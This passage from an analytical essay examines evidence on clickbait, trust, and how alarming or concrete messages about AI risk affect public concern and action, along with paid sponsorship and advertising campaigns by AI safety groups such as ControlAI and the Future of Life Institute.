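Because Molyneux and Coddington hid the publisher, they could not measure trust in a source. They cite a 2019 experiment by Ashley Muddiman and Joshua Scacco, in which headlines written to provoke outrage made people see the news source as less credible and left them less inclined to engage with it again. Editors at the Washington Post told the media scholar Matthew Hindman that choosing headlines for maximum clicks had lowered the paper's traffic, because those headlines put off the readers most likely to go on to a second or third article. If so, the headline that gets the most clicks in a test can still reduce a publisher's total traffic. But this account rests on recollection, and the Post did not publish the data behind it.

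The closest evidence on trust in a whole field comes from two preregistered experiments, in which the researchers recorded their predictions and analysis plans beforehand. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) reports results from 1,608 people on Mechanical Turk and 1,303 recruited through an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. They read the same jobs report under either a plain headline ("Trump economic policies working") or a partisan one ("Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!"). Both groups trusted online and traditional media about equally and remembered as many facts.

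Nearly a third of the Facebook group dropped out when they had to click through to the story, so the Facebook half of the evidence is weak. The treatment was also very mild, since the researchers changed one headline but not the article. Americans' trust in the news media has been falling since the 1970s, and someone with decades of opinions about journalists is unlikely to revise them after a single headline about jobs.

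Doubtful material might also make reliable material beside it less credible. In *A Platform Penalty for News?*, Agadjanian, Cruger and colleagues (2022) tested this in a preregistered experiment, along with the simpler possibility that people discount anything they see on social media. They confirmed the simpler one, finding that readers considered information less credible when it appeared on Facebook. AI safety channels may lose credibility in a similar way on YouTube, however sober their titles are, but the critics fear the other effect, in which one channel's exaggeration makes a researcher on another channel less believable.

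Recent work on YouTube has focused largely on detecting clickbait. *ThumbnailTruth* (2025) and *Separating Clicks from Baits* (2026) both describe how to use AI models to spot misleading thumbnails. For *YTClickbait21K* (2026), three people judged each video's packaging, and the majority decided whether it was clickbait. Such tools would let someone compare how often AI safety channels and other science channels mislead viewers, but they don't measure how viewers feel about a channel afterwards.

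*PaperTok* (2026), a study of short videos about research, addresses trust in science communicators more directly, though it used interviews instead of an experiment. Participants thought a human presence was the main sign of credibility. One said that seeing the YouTuber Cleo Abram's face for half a second at the start made them more willing to keep watching, because they knew she covered interesting science. Others distrusted artificial voices and noticed when a video didn't cite the paper it was describing. These interviews suggest that Aric Floyd's face on screen and a visible list of sources may matter more to viewers' trust than the wording of a title, which fits the finding about sloppy writing.

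### Newspapers and AI safety groups

The news results probably apply to AI safety videos, because someone scrolling through YouTube who has never heard of AI in Context or Species is in much the same position as Molyneux and Coddington's readers, who had only the text to go on. Most viewers have probably never heard of an AI safety community, so if a title disappoints them, they will blame the YouTuber or just scroll on.

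But a newspaper's claims are easier to check. Readers who doubt the story about the corncobs can look up the police report, but viewers can't look up whether superintelligence will kill everyone, so they have to rely much more on who is saying it. The field is also small and depends on a few well-known names. When the Species video told viewers that "the godfathers of AI" endorsed its results, it relied on the reputations of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as its own. Opinions about AI safety researchers are also newer than opinions about the press, so a bad first impression could matter more.

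These experiments also left out the people whose trust matters most, such as legislators' staff and machine-learning researchers. Paid online participants can stand in for a general audience but not for these groups, who know enough to spot an exaggeration and may hold it against everyone who shares the speaker's view.

The experiments also gave participants only ten minutes with one or two stories, so they can't show what happens after a hundred. Upworthy's click-through rates fell as the site aged, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because its style had lost its novelty. Facebook then hurt the site much more. In November 2013, it began to demote stories that readers quickly abandoned, and a year later Upworthy had 20 million monthly visitors, down from more than 80 million. In 2016, Facebook also began to penalise publishers that often posted clickbait, and in 2017 it extended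 the penalty to individual posts. Upworthy's headlines may each have done almost no damage to readers' trust, but the site lost most of its audience by using them habitually.

The findings about single stories probably also apply to AI videos from unfamiliar channels. The finding that one headline doesn't change trust in "the media" is much weaker evidence about trust in a small field whose reputation is still forming.

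### How much trust would cancel the extra clicks

Figures from Robertson and colleagues and from Molyneux and Coddington allow a rough calculation. Suppose, as in the break-even condition, that a message is worth its reach times its fidelity times the trust it earns, and let the credibility score, counted upwards from its minimum of 1, stand in for trust. The Cornell story averaged 3.96, or 2.96 above the minimum. One negative word raises reach by 2.3%. If fidelity stays the same, the loss of credibility that would cancel the extra clicks is

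(1 − 1/1.023) × 2.96 ≈ 0.067 points

The measured loss was 0.063 for the Cornell story and 0.050 for the corncob story, where the break-even loss is 0.058. At face value, the clickbait headlines lose about as much as a negative word gains.

This comparison is a little unfair to clickbait, because it sets the credibility lost from a whole teasing headline against the clicks gained from a single negative word. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias's figures for vagueness allow a better comparison. In the most favourable case, a vaguer headline raised clicks by about 10%, and credibility would have to fall by 0.28 points to cancel that gain. That is more than four times the measured loss, and larger than the 0.18-point loss at the bad end of the margin of error. When a teasing title works well, doubts about the story itself therefore seem unlikely to outweigh the extra clicks.

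The calculation gives a different result for a whole field. One negative word brings 320 more clicks per million impressions. If other AI safety communicators together reach a million people, a fall of 0.001 points in average trust in them, on the five-point scale, would cancel that gain. An experiment would need several million people in each group to detect so small a change. Even if the whole loss fell on the one in ten people who saw the headline, each would lose only 0.01 points of trust, about a tenth of Molyneux and Coddington's margin of error. A null result from an experiment of their size therefore can't rule out a loss large enough to cancel the gain in clicks.

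A larger gain in views could offset a much larger loss of trust. Spartz's new title took his video from a flop to ten million views, and on the same assumptions, no fall in trust among a million people could outweigh that gain. An objection to his title would have to be about what those viewers came away believing, or about the trust of a few officials and scientists whose opinions matter far more than an ordinary viewer's.

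## Experiments and surveys on alarming messages about AI

A headline that wins clicks and keeps readers' trust does little for a campaign if nobody acts afterwards. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether alarming messages about AI change what people worry about, and a few have also measured what people then do. Many campaigners have concluded that they shouldn't lead with extinction. The evidence supports them for mass campaigns, but it is more limited than they suggest.

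### Eleven arguments and a petition

Polls show that most people are concerned about AI and want stronger regulation, yet few of them demonstrate, lobby or join a campaign. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, called this the "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund and wanted to explain it. The group planned to show different people arguments about different harms, then compare what they said they would do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition.

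It ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults and registered its plans in advance. According to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which carries the group's own account, the trial covered 11 arguments about harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to the field, gives four of the scores for willingness to act.

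| Harm | Score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Relationship harms | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Neither account explains how Social Change Lab built the index. The strongest argument scores exactly 100, so the team probably gave the best performer 100 and scaled the others to match. The weakest scores 14, so zero is probably the result for something outside the list, such as a group that read no argument.

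If that is right, the scores measure how the arguments compare with each other but not how much any of them achieved. Suppose that 20% of people would act without reading anything. If the environmental argument raised that to 27% and the extinction argument to 21%, they would score 100 and 14. They would get the same scores if they raised it to only 20.7% and 20.1%, but then a campaigner's choice between them would make little difference.

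The founder also reports that over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and takes this as proof that the trial measured action as well as stated opinions. But the figure covers everyone in the trial, so we can't tell from it whether people who read about extinction signed less often. If each participant read one argument, as in the original plan, there were about 315 people per argument. With a quarter of them signing, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about seven percentage points, so the trial could only have detected large differences in signing.

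ZNetwork reports that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. The founder says it was the only emotion that predicted action at all. Social Change Lab could randomise the arguments but not people's feelings, so this is a correlation. People who already resent technology companies may get angry more easily and also be more willing to sign. Still, like the Upworthy result on fearful words, the finding gives little support to Drew Spartz's reliance on fear.

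Social Change Lab has some stake in the result. Its proposal lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders, and that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration makes it harder for such interests to shape the analysis, but a team could still write a better paragraph about water than about superintelligence.

The founder finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in what PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, called its biggest protest. A petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

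This is a poor comparison, because marching takes far longer than signing. The march also didn't test the extinction message alone, since half of the groups' contingent came from Pull the Plug, a new organisation that campaigns on AI's existing harms, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The Siliconversations video that promised to stop AI from killing the viewer led to at least 2,000 emails to representatives, slightly more than the number of people who signed in Pennsylvania.

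A better comparison for those emails is the more than 96,000 that Seattle residents sent to the city council before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. Data centres seem to mobilise far more people, but they also give people something to do, since each one needs a planning application, a water permit and approval from elected officials, who can refuse. A campaign against extinction seldom has a council meeting to send people to, so its message may look weaker than it is, partly because people have no obvious next step.

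### Which message people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the other main study with evidence against the extinction frame. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

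The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about three times. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they couldn't rate everything highly, which is a common problem in surveys.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children ranked second. Results also varied least between the three messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. They ranked worst or second worst in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

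Trippenbach and colleagues describe the survey as a test of what would make people act, but they asked which message was most compelling, and people may find a message compelling without acting on it. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their worries to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. That may explain why jobs came first in this survey but scored only 58 in Social Change Lab's trial, which asked about willingness to act.

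The results also depend on which messages were tested. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include environmental harm, the theme that did best in Britain. An online experiment by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, suggests that it might have done well, since negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Each theme had only three messages, so a single weak one could lower its average substantially. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score of the mental health theme. Without it, the theme would have scored zero, which means that people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. The low score for existential risk also rests on only three sentences, and someone else might write better ones.

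A forced choice also shows only which messages people preferred, not whether any of them failed, because someone who found all 18 alarming would still have had to reject some.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score with three ideas from psychology. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own experience. Much of the evidence for these ideas comes from other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care, and the message test does not separate them. (The founder's post lists the third barrier as the lack of a hero or victim, which is a different idea.)

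In a footnote, they discuss nuclear war, an obvious counterexample. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack on the United States, with changing public opinion and policy, but note that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the Second World War. This reasonable explanation suggests that the trouble with AI extinction is its unfamiliarity more than its scale, which would also explain why weapons of mass destruction did better.

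Vivid stories might help communicate AI risks. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* found that the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was also the only invented one, as the others came from news reports. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk when it was detached from people's lives.

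### Alarm about the future and worry about the present

Critics of the extinction frame also say it distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

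This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister who has time for only one AI bill, for example, must choose what to put in it.

These participants evidently took in enough of the message to become more worried, which is also some evidence against the claim that people shut out messages about their own extinction. The trouble may come later, when worried people have to decide whether to act.

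A much smaller study surveyed people who had listened to the full argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event included a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared attendees' anonymous answers from before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

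The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60% and 60 to 80%, and Kestin and Soares recorded the midpoint, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people near the middle move up one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
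|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The final row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The newcomers' shift gives some support to the view that a blunt warning can persuade if the speaker has time to argue for it. The experts' shift fits Neel Nanda's worry that overconfidence loses informed listeners, but it comes from only two people.

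The study has no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. People who had just heard a speaker argue for a high number may have felt some pressure to give one. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimate started at 50%, against a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares could match surveys from before and after the talk for only 89 of the roughly 180 people present. Another 40 answered beforehand but not afterwards, and they may have been the least impressed. Soares also had an interest in the result as both the speaker and a co-author. The study measured only belief, and nobody counted how many of the audience later wrote to a legislator.

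### Sharing, feeling and acting

Climate campaigners have argued for much longer than AI safety communicators about whether frightening people works, and researchers have run larger experiments on climate messages. The largest is a 2024 trial by Vlasceanu and colleagues, which compared different kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message was the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, but people who read it put less effort into a task that paid for tree planting than people who read nothing.

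This is probably the most troubling result in the literature for AI safety channels. A channel that tracked its shares would have kept the gloomy message, and its analytics would not have shown the drop in tree planting. But planting trees is a different kind of action from asking for a law, and someone who has lost hope in planting trees may still want a law.

Appeals to sympathy did no better than gloomy ones in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, an experiment by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned American parents to read about two possible climates in 2050, one after weak action and one after strong action. The parents read either a factual report, letters from an unnamed person in the future, or letters that an AI model had written in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and home town.

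Both kinds of letter increased parents' concern for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy, where estimated changes were close to zero, or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parents' own child did no better than letters from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely, which may have offset some of the benefit of increased sympathy.

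The result on donations is uncertain. Parents who read their child's letters were four percentage points more likely to donate, but the margin of error runs from a two-point decrease to a ten-point increase. The main analysis also counted only parents who opened both scenarios, which left 659 in the factual group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups started out about equal in size, more parents dropped out when given the emotional letters than when given the factual report.

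Letters had worked better in the earlier 63-country trial, where asking people to write to someone in a future generation was among the best ways to raise support for climate policy. Writing a letter takes more effort than reading one, and a video can only offer a letter to read.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of emotional appeals against other methods. The researchers asked 14,779 British adults to chat with leading AI models instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A control group chatted about something neutral. The researchers counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form.

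In the second of two studies, a conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies in that study, and all eight worked.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| All methods combined | +23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Building up from small commitments | +20.6 points |
| Emotional activation and three others | between +16.2 and +20.6 points |
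| Information about the issue | +16.2 points |

Emotional activation therefore had some effect but did not stand out. Helping people plan the action worked slightly better, which supports Trazzi's view that a video should be built around the action its makers want viewers to take.

Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Across conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects, though with 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, they could have detected only a strong one. Even so, their results make it risky to assume, as Trippenbach and colleagues do, that the message people find most compelling will also get the most people to act.

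The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause and the behaviour of people who did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting their attention, since the choice of technique matters so little once they are listening. This resembles the argument for attention-optimized tactics. But these participants were paid to keep listening, and a chatbot that answers each person's doubts has advantages over a video.

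### From 67% to 36%

The founder claims in a LessWrong post that, according to the Seismic Foundation, concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite more warnings. If extinction messages worked, one might expect years of them to have made the public steadily more worried.

There are good reasons to doubt the 67% figure. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single round of surveys can't show a change over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll, which may have asked a different question in different countries. Seismic's own staff also describe the trend differently. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote a few months after the survey that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, citing Seismic's report among their sources. By April 2026, the British think tank IPPR described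 public concern about AI as "rising sharply", in a summary carried by Wired-Gov.

Small differences in wording can lead to very different headlines. The table lists American results reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Kestin and Soares, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Poll | Statement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | AI-caused extinction is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
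| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | I worry at least a fair amount about AI in daily life | 28% |
| YouGov, July 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | AI is at least somewhat likely to escape human control | 63% |

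Campaigners can't use the figures of 22% in 2023 and 53% in 2025 to show that fear of extinction more than doubled, because the questions differ, and "somewhat likely" is an easier answer to give than "moderately likely" within a set period. Concern may well have risen, but measuring the increase would require asking comparable people the same question each time.

The polls are more consistent in showing that AI is a low priority for most people. Nearly three quarters of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life in 2023, though most voters that summer said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the five countries Seismic surveyed, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. These results show the difference between opinion and salience, which is how much an issue counts when people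 vote or act. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still saw this gap in November 2026, writing in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but "it isn't yet extremely important to them".

Salience matters because politicians can safely ignore a view that changes nobody's vote. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The founder thinks lobbyists win while an issue gets little public attention and lose some of their power when it starts to decide elections. If so, a hundred thousand people who will vote on the issue could change much more than another million who only agree that AI is dangerous.

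The gap may be closing, as *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that people's views on AI are "increasingly shaping how people vote". Wiblin thinks opinion is changing fast and that future AI incidents will speed up the change. If he is right, events will raise the salience of AI more than any choice of message, and the results from 2025 may already be out of date.

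### The least mobilising message may be the true one

None of these experiments provide evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. An organisation that believes it will, but leads with water bills because they test better, is hiding its main reason for campaigning, even if its statements about water are accurate. Soares blamed the same kind of concealment for the way politicians misread California's SB 1047.

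Proximate harms may also mobilise people for the wrong goal. Residents who fight a data centre want it gone, and the company can build it somewhere else without changing how it trains its models. The founder replies that narrow harms can lead to broad laws. In Britain, a coroner linked the death of a girl named Molly Russell partly to online content. Her death helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which ministers have kept extending. AI laws that began with children or jobs might likewise create the testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that catastrophic risk requires. The founder calls this overlap the least proven part of the argument, but it matters most to people whose main concern is extinction, since a rule about chatbots for teenagers would do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence.

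A campaign could start with a present harm and go on to the larger danger. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that hearing about the larger danger would not displace concern about the present harm. The founder bets that a parent who learns why nobody can make a companion chatbot reliably safe will start to see the wider problem. None of these experiments tested this sequence, or measured whether people feel tricked when a video about their electricity bill turns into one about the end of the world.

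The choice of message also depends on the audience. A mass campaign needs the average person to do something small, which is what Social Change Lab measured. ControlAI used the extinction message to win public support from more than a hundred British parliamentarians. Legislators are few enough to meet in person, and each can act on an argument without waiting for a mass movement.

A channel that wants viewers to change careers needs a strong response from only a few people. Trippenbach and colleagues concede in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, and conclude that its members are unusual. The channel is trying to reach such unusual people, but an experiment of the usual size would probably miss them. If an extinction video led one viewer in a thousand to spend their working life on the problem, there would be a 74% chance that a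 test group of 300 contained no such person, and the video could still rank last among the videos tested.

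## Paid sponsorship, advertising and creator programmes

Campaigners have to find an audience that will listen, whereas researchers can pay people to read a message to the end. Several AI safety groups now pay to reach an audience, buying sponsored videos, television advertising and weeks of creators' time. The AI industry's allies have bought much the same things.

### Renting an audience

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence and has almost no audience of its own. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the videos on its YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million views. An episode that ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, a science channel that Hank Green presents, got 1.8 million.

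Advertisements and sponsored episodes both count as paid reach, but an advertiser pays YouTube to show a video to people who were trying to watch something else, whereas a sponsor pays a creator to make a video. The sponsored video then depends on YouTube's recommendation system for impressions, like any other. So the SciShow episode's 1.8 million views are some evidence of real interest, though many SciShow viewers will watch whatever the channel puts out.

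Hardly any viewers of the two paid videos moved on to ControlAI's own channel. Even if all of the channel's 8,000 views came from them, that would be one for every 425 paid views. ControlAI may not mind, because it sends people to its website instead. But it will have to pay again whenever it wants a large audience, whereas AI in Context gained 197,000 subscribers from its first video.

Rational Animations' *What if AI just keeps getting smarter?* shows how much a sponsor can shape a video. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, chief executive of the sponsor, ControlAI, which also gave several rounds of feedback. The video gives viewers an argument they can check. The narrator traces AI progress from the chatbots of 2019 through human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity, and says people would probably die out because such systems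 would have no reason to spare them. He calls this the default path, admits that the future could go other ways, and answers the objections that AIs don't really think and that progress will hit a wall.

Viewers learn about the sponsor only at the end, when the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" and asks people to visit its website. He doesn't mention that ControlAI's chief executive helped to write the script, although the channel said so when it posted the text on the EA Forum. If viewers watch about 30% of a long video on average, most of them leave before the credit and the call to action. That may be another reason why a ControlAI collaboration with the channel led to far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video.

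### What the messages achieved

ControlAI (2026) says that between December 2024 and January 2026 it published 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them. Over the same period, more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to legislators in the United States and Britain, an average of about five per person.

ControlAI doesn't say how many of these messages came from the videos. If each of the 14 videos had brought in 2,000 emails, as the Siliconversations video did, they would account for 28,000 messages, less than a fifth of the total. Either some videos brought in far more, or most of the messages came from other sources, such as advertising and news coverage.

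It is also unclear how much the messages influenced lawmakers. More than 110 British lawmakers have backed ControlAI's campaign, and on its home page ControlAI credits this "in part" to the thousands of messages they received. But about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, and it began by contacting all of them cold, so the meetings may explain most of the support.

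Canada provides a rough comparison, since the message totals cover only Britain and the United States. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Miotti, Amadori and Alfour report that a single employee with no background in policy briefed 89 Canadian lawmakers in about half a year, and that parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed. Direct meetings can evidently get results without mass letter-writing, although letters may still make politicians more willing to meet. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns, including ones by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. It rates further funding for ControlAI's work with lawmakers as likely to be among the best uses of money for anyone worried about extinction, but that rating doesn't show whether sponsored videos are worth funding.

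ControlAI would nevertheless like to buy far more public attention. Miotti and colleagues expect the average person to need at least seven to ten encounters with each key message to remember it, and think $50 million a year would pay for about two billion advertising impressions as well as the lobbying. That would be enough to show one message seven to ten times to 200 to 285 million people, or several messages to fewer people. None of the experiments on AI messages tested that much repetition.

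The LessWrong post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* estimates that this budget would give about a 10% chance of winning a ban on artificial superintelligence. One reader objected that the only support for the headline was a footnote saying the probabilities came mostly from "gut feeling". Another replied that rationalists state gut-level probabilities all the time. Both were right, but a precise number in a headline suggests a calculation, and the title on ControlAI's own site leaves out the 10% figure.

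### Hank Green and the missing word

Miotti and colleagues say they talk to the public only about extinction, because vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws. The SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored, "We've Lost Control of AI", did not follow that rule. It cites a 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". *Zebras all the way down*, a viewer's draft essay on fromjason.xyz, notes that Green paraphrased these words as "addressing the risk of AI" and quoted only what came after them.

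Green's statement to the Inquirer suggests a simpler explanation than the viewer's guess that he was embarrassed. He said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he wasn't sure. If so, he declined to present the sponsor's strongest claim as his own, which is to his credit. But it also meant that ControlAI's most-watched sponsored video played down the claim ControlAI most wants people to hear.

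The sponsorship is still awkward because ControlAI paid to benefit from viewers' trust in Green, and someone who watched only this episode would reasonably assume that he shared the sponsor's alarm.

Several viewers questioned the sponsor's motives. The essay complains that the episode seems to draw on many experts but relies on three loosely connected groups: ControlAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind the 2023 statement. The video *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI* accuses the industry of using hypothetical extinction to distract people from disinformation and its own accountability. *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, by someone who has worked in software since the 1980s, extends the charge to the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill.

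This is unconvincing as an account of ControlAI, because a group that wants to outlaw superintelligence has little reason to promote the companies racing to build it. The money may not have been the main grievance either. The software professional lists a video on Green's own channel as much worse than the SciShow one, and Green says his recent AI interviews on that channel had no sponsor.

But the suspicion did spread. In a forum thread about one of these rebuttals, a commenter called corbin thought the rebuttal was very bad, but it led corbin to look into who backs Siliconversations, which it mentioned only briefly. These are a handful of critics out of 1.8 million views, and nobody has surveyed the other viewers. Naming the sponsor gave the critics something to investigate, but they would have had a much stronger case if SciShow had hidden the sponsor and been found out.

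### Ordinary faces and eight-week fellowships

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays for creators and advertising. Its digital media accelerator has funded 30 projects since 2025, and the application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would come to $1.2 million a year, or about $40,000 for each of 30 projects.

FLI's campaign Protect What's Human is much bigger. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is manufacturing our AI anxiety?", 2026) says that FLI launched it in February 2026 with up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina alone got $1.2 million of television, streaming and social media advertising, as much as the accelerator's spending for a full year. At the three cents a view that Abramovitch estimated for YouTube advertising, that would buy 40 million views, or three to four for each of the state's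 11 million residents. That is at best about half of ControlAI's minimum, though a campaign can concentrate on the people most likely to vote.

FLI and ControlAI are also paying for different messages. FLI's main advertisements show children on bicycles, a farmer and a carpenter, with almost no technology on screen. The campaign's announcement quotes Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. ControlAI considers vague dislike of AI useless or worse, and by its reasoning such advertising risks creating it. The experiments on messages suggest, however, that this kind of advertising is the better way to get ordinary people to act.

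FLI's campaign also recruits creators through a public relations firm called People First. Huxiu describes a sign-up page aimed at construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, with no minimum following. Creators draft a post within a common framework, revise it, publish it and receive payment 10 to 15 working days later.

This is a bigger honesty problem than the SciShow deal. Viewers know that Green is a professional who accepts sponsors, but they will take a teacher's video about AI as the teacher's own opinion, which is presumably why the firm wants teachers. Some of those teachers will believe what they post. We can't judge whether the posts mislead anyone without knowing whether they name the campaign, which Huxiu doesn't report. Huxiu is hostile to paid messaging on both sides of the AI debate, and its description of the posts as manufactured public opinion assumes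 that the recruits don't already believe what they say.

The Center for AI Safety is using staff to build something similar. Huxiu reports that in June 2026 the center advertised a social media job paying $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The duties included finding creators and clip-makers to repost the center's material, described in the advertisement as work to "build the amplifier network".

The Frame Fellowship asks for less control. For eight weeks it supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone from BookTok, TikTok's book community. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. Janet Oganah could therefore keep talking about jobs to her audience, which is about 70% women and spread across Africa, Britain and the United States. Because the funder chooses the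 subject but not the conclusion, the videos may miss its main point, but the creators don't have to say anything they doubt. Mox planned a longer version, with 20 people working full time in person for three months, and pitched it as "attention arbitrage", or buying attention where it is cheap. The number of fellows still making videos about AI a year later would be a better measure of such programmes than their views in the first eight weeks.

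### Telling bought views from organic ones

Sponsored videos and fellowships leave it to the public to choose what to watch. Advertising doesn't, and YouTube's public view counts can mix the two. Trazzi, who makes the TikTok clips, uses the ratio of likes to views as a check. Some of the people who choose a video will like it, while those who sit through it on the way to something else almost never do. If m is the measured ratio, o the ratio among organic viewers and a the ratio among people who saw an advertisement, then

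share of views bought = (o − m) / (o − a)

The AI 2027 video has a like-to-view ratio of about 4.1%. Suppose another video on the same subject has a million views and 10,000 likes, a ratio of 1%, and that 0.2% of viewers reached by advertising like it (an invented figure). If its other viewers like it at the AI 2027 rate, the estimated share of its views that came from advertising is (4.1 − 1) / (4.1 − 0.2), or about 80%.

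The result depends heavily on the value chosen for o. If o is set to 5.8%, the ratio for AI in Context's MechaHitler video, the formula implies that someone bought about 30% of the AI 2027 video's views. A much simpler explanation is that a video with three times the audience reaches more people who are only mildly interested. Small differences between videos therefore mean little, but a very low ratio is a reason to ask the creator for the traffic breakdown, which YouTube gives to channel owners. The test also can't detect sponsorship, because SciShow's viewers like a sponsored episode much as they would any other.

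Paid views may not lead to organic ones. Viewers who arrive through an advertisement are more likely to leave early and less likely to subscribe, so YouTube has little reason to recommend the video. Their responses can also be a poor guide to how other viewers will respond, as the AI in Context team found when it tested thumbnails with advertisements. Advertising may still help a new channel find its first interested viewers, but if a video's view count stops rising when the budget runs out, the video hasn't found an audience of its own.

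### What American law requires

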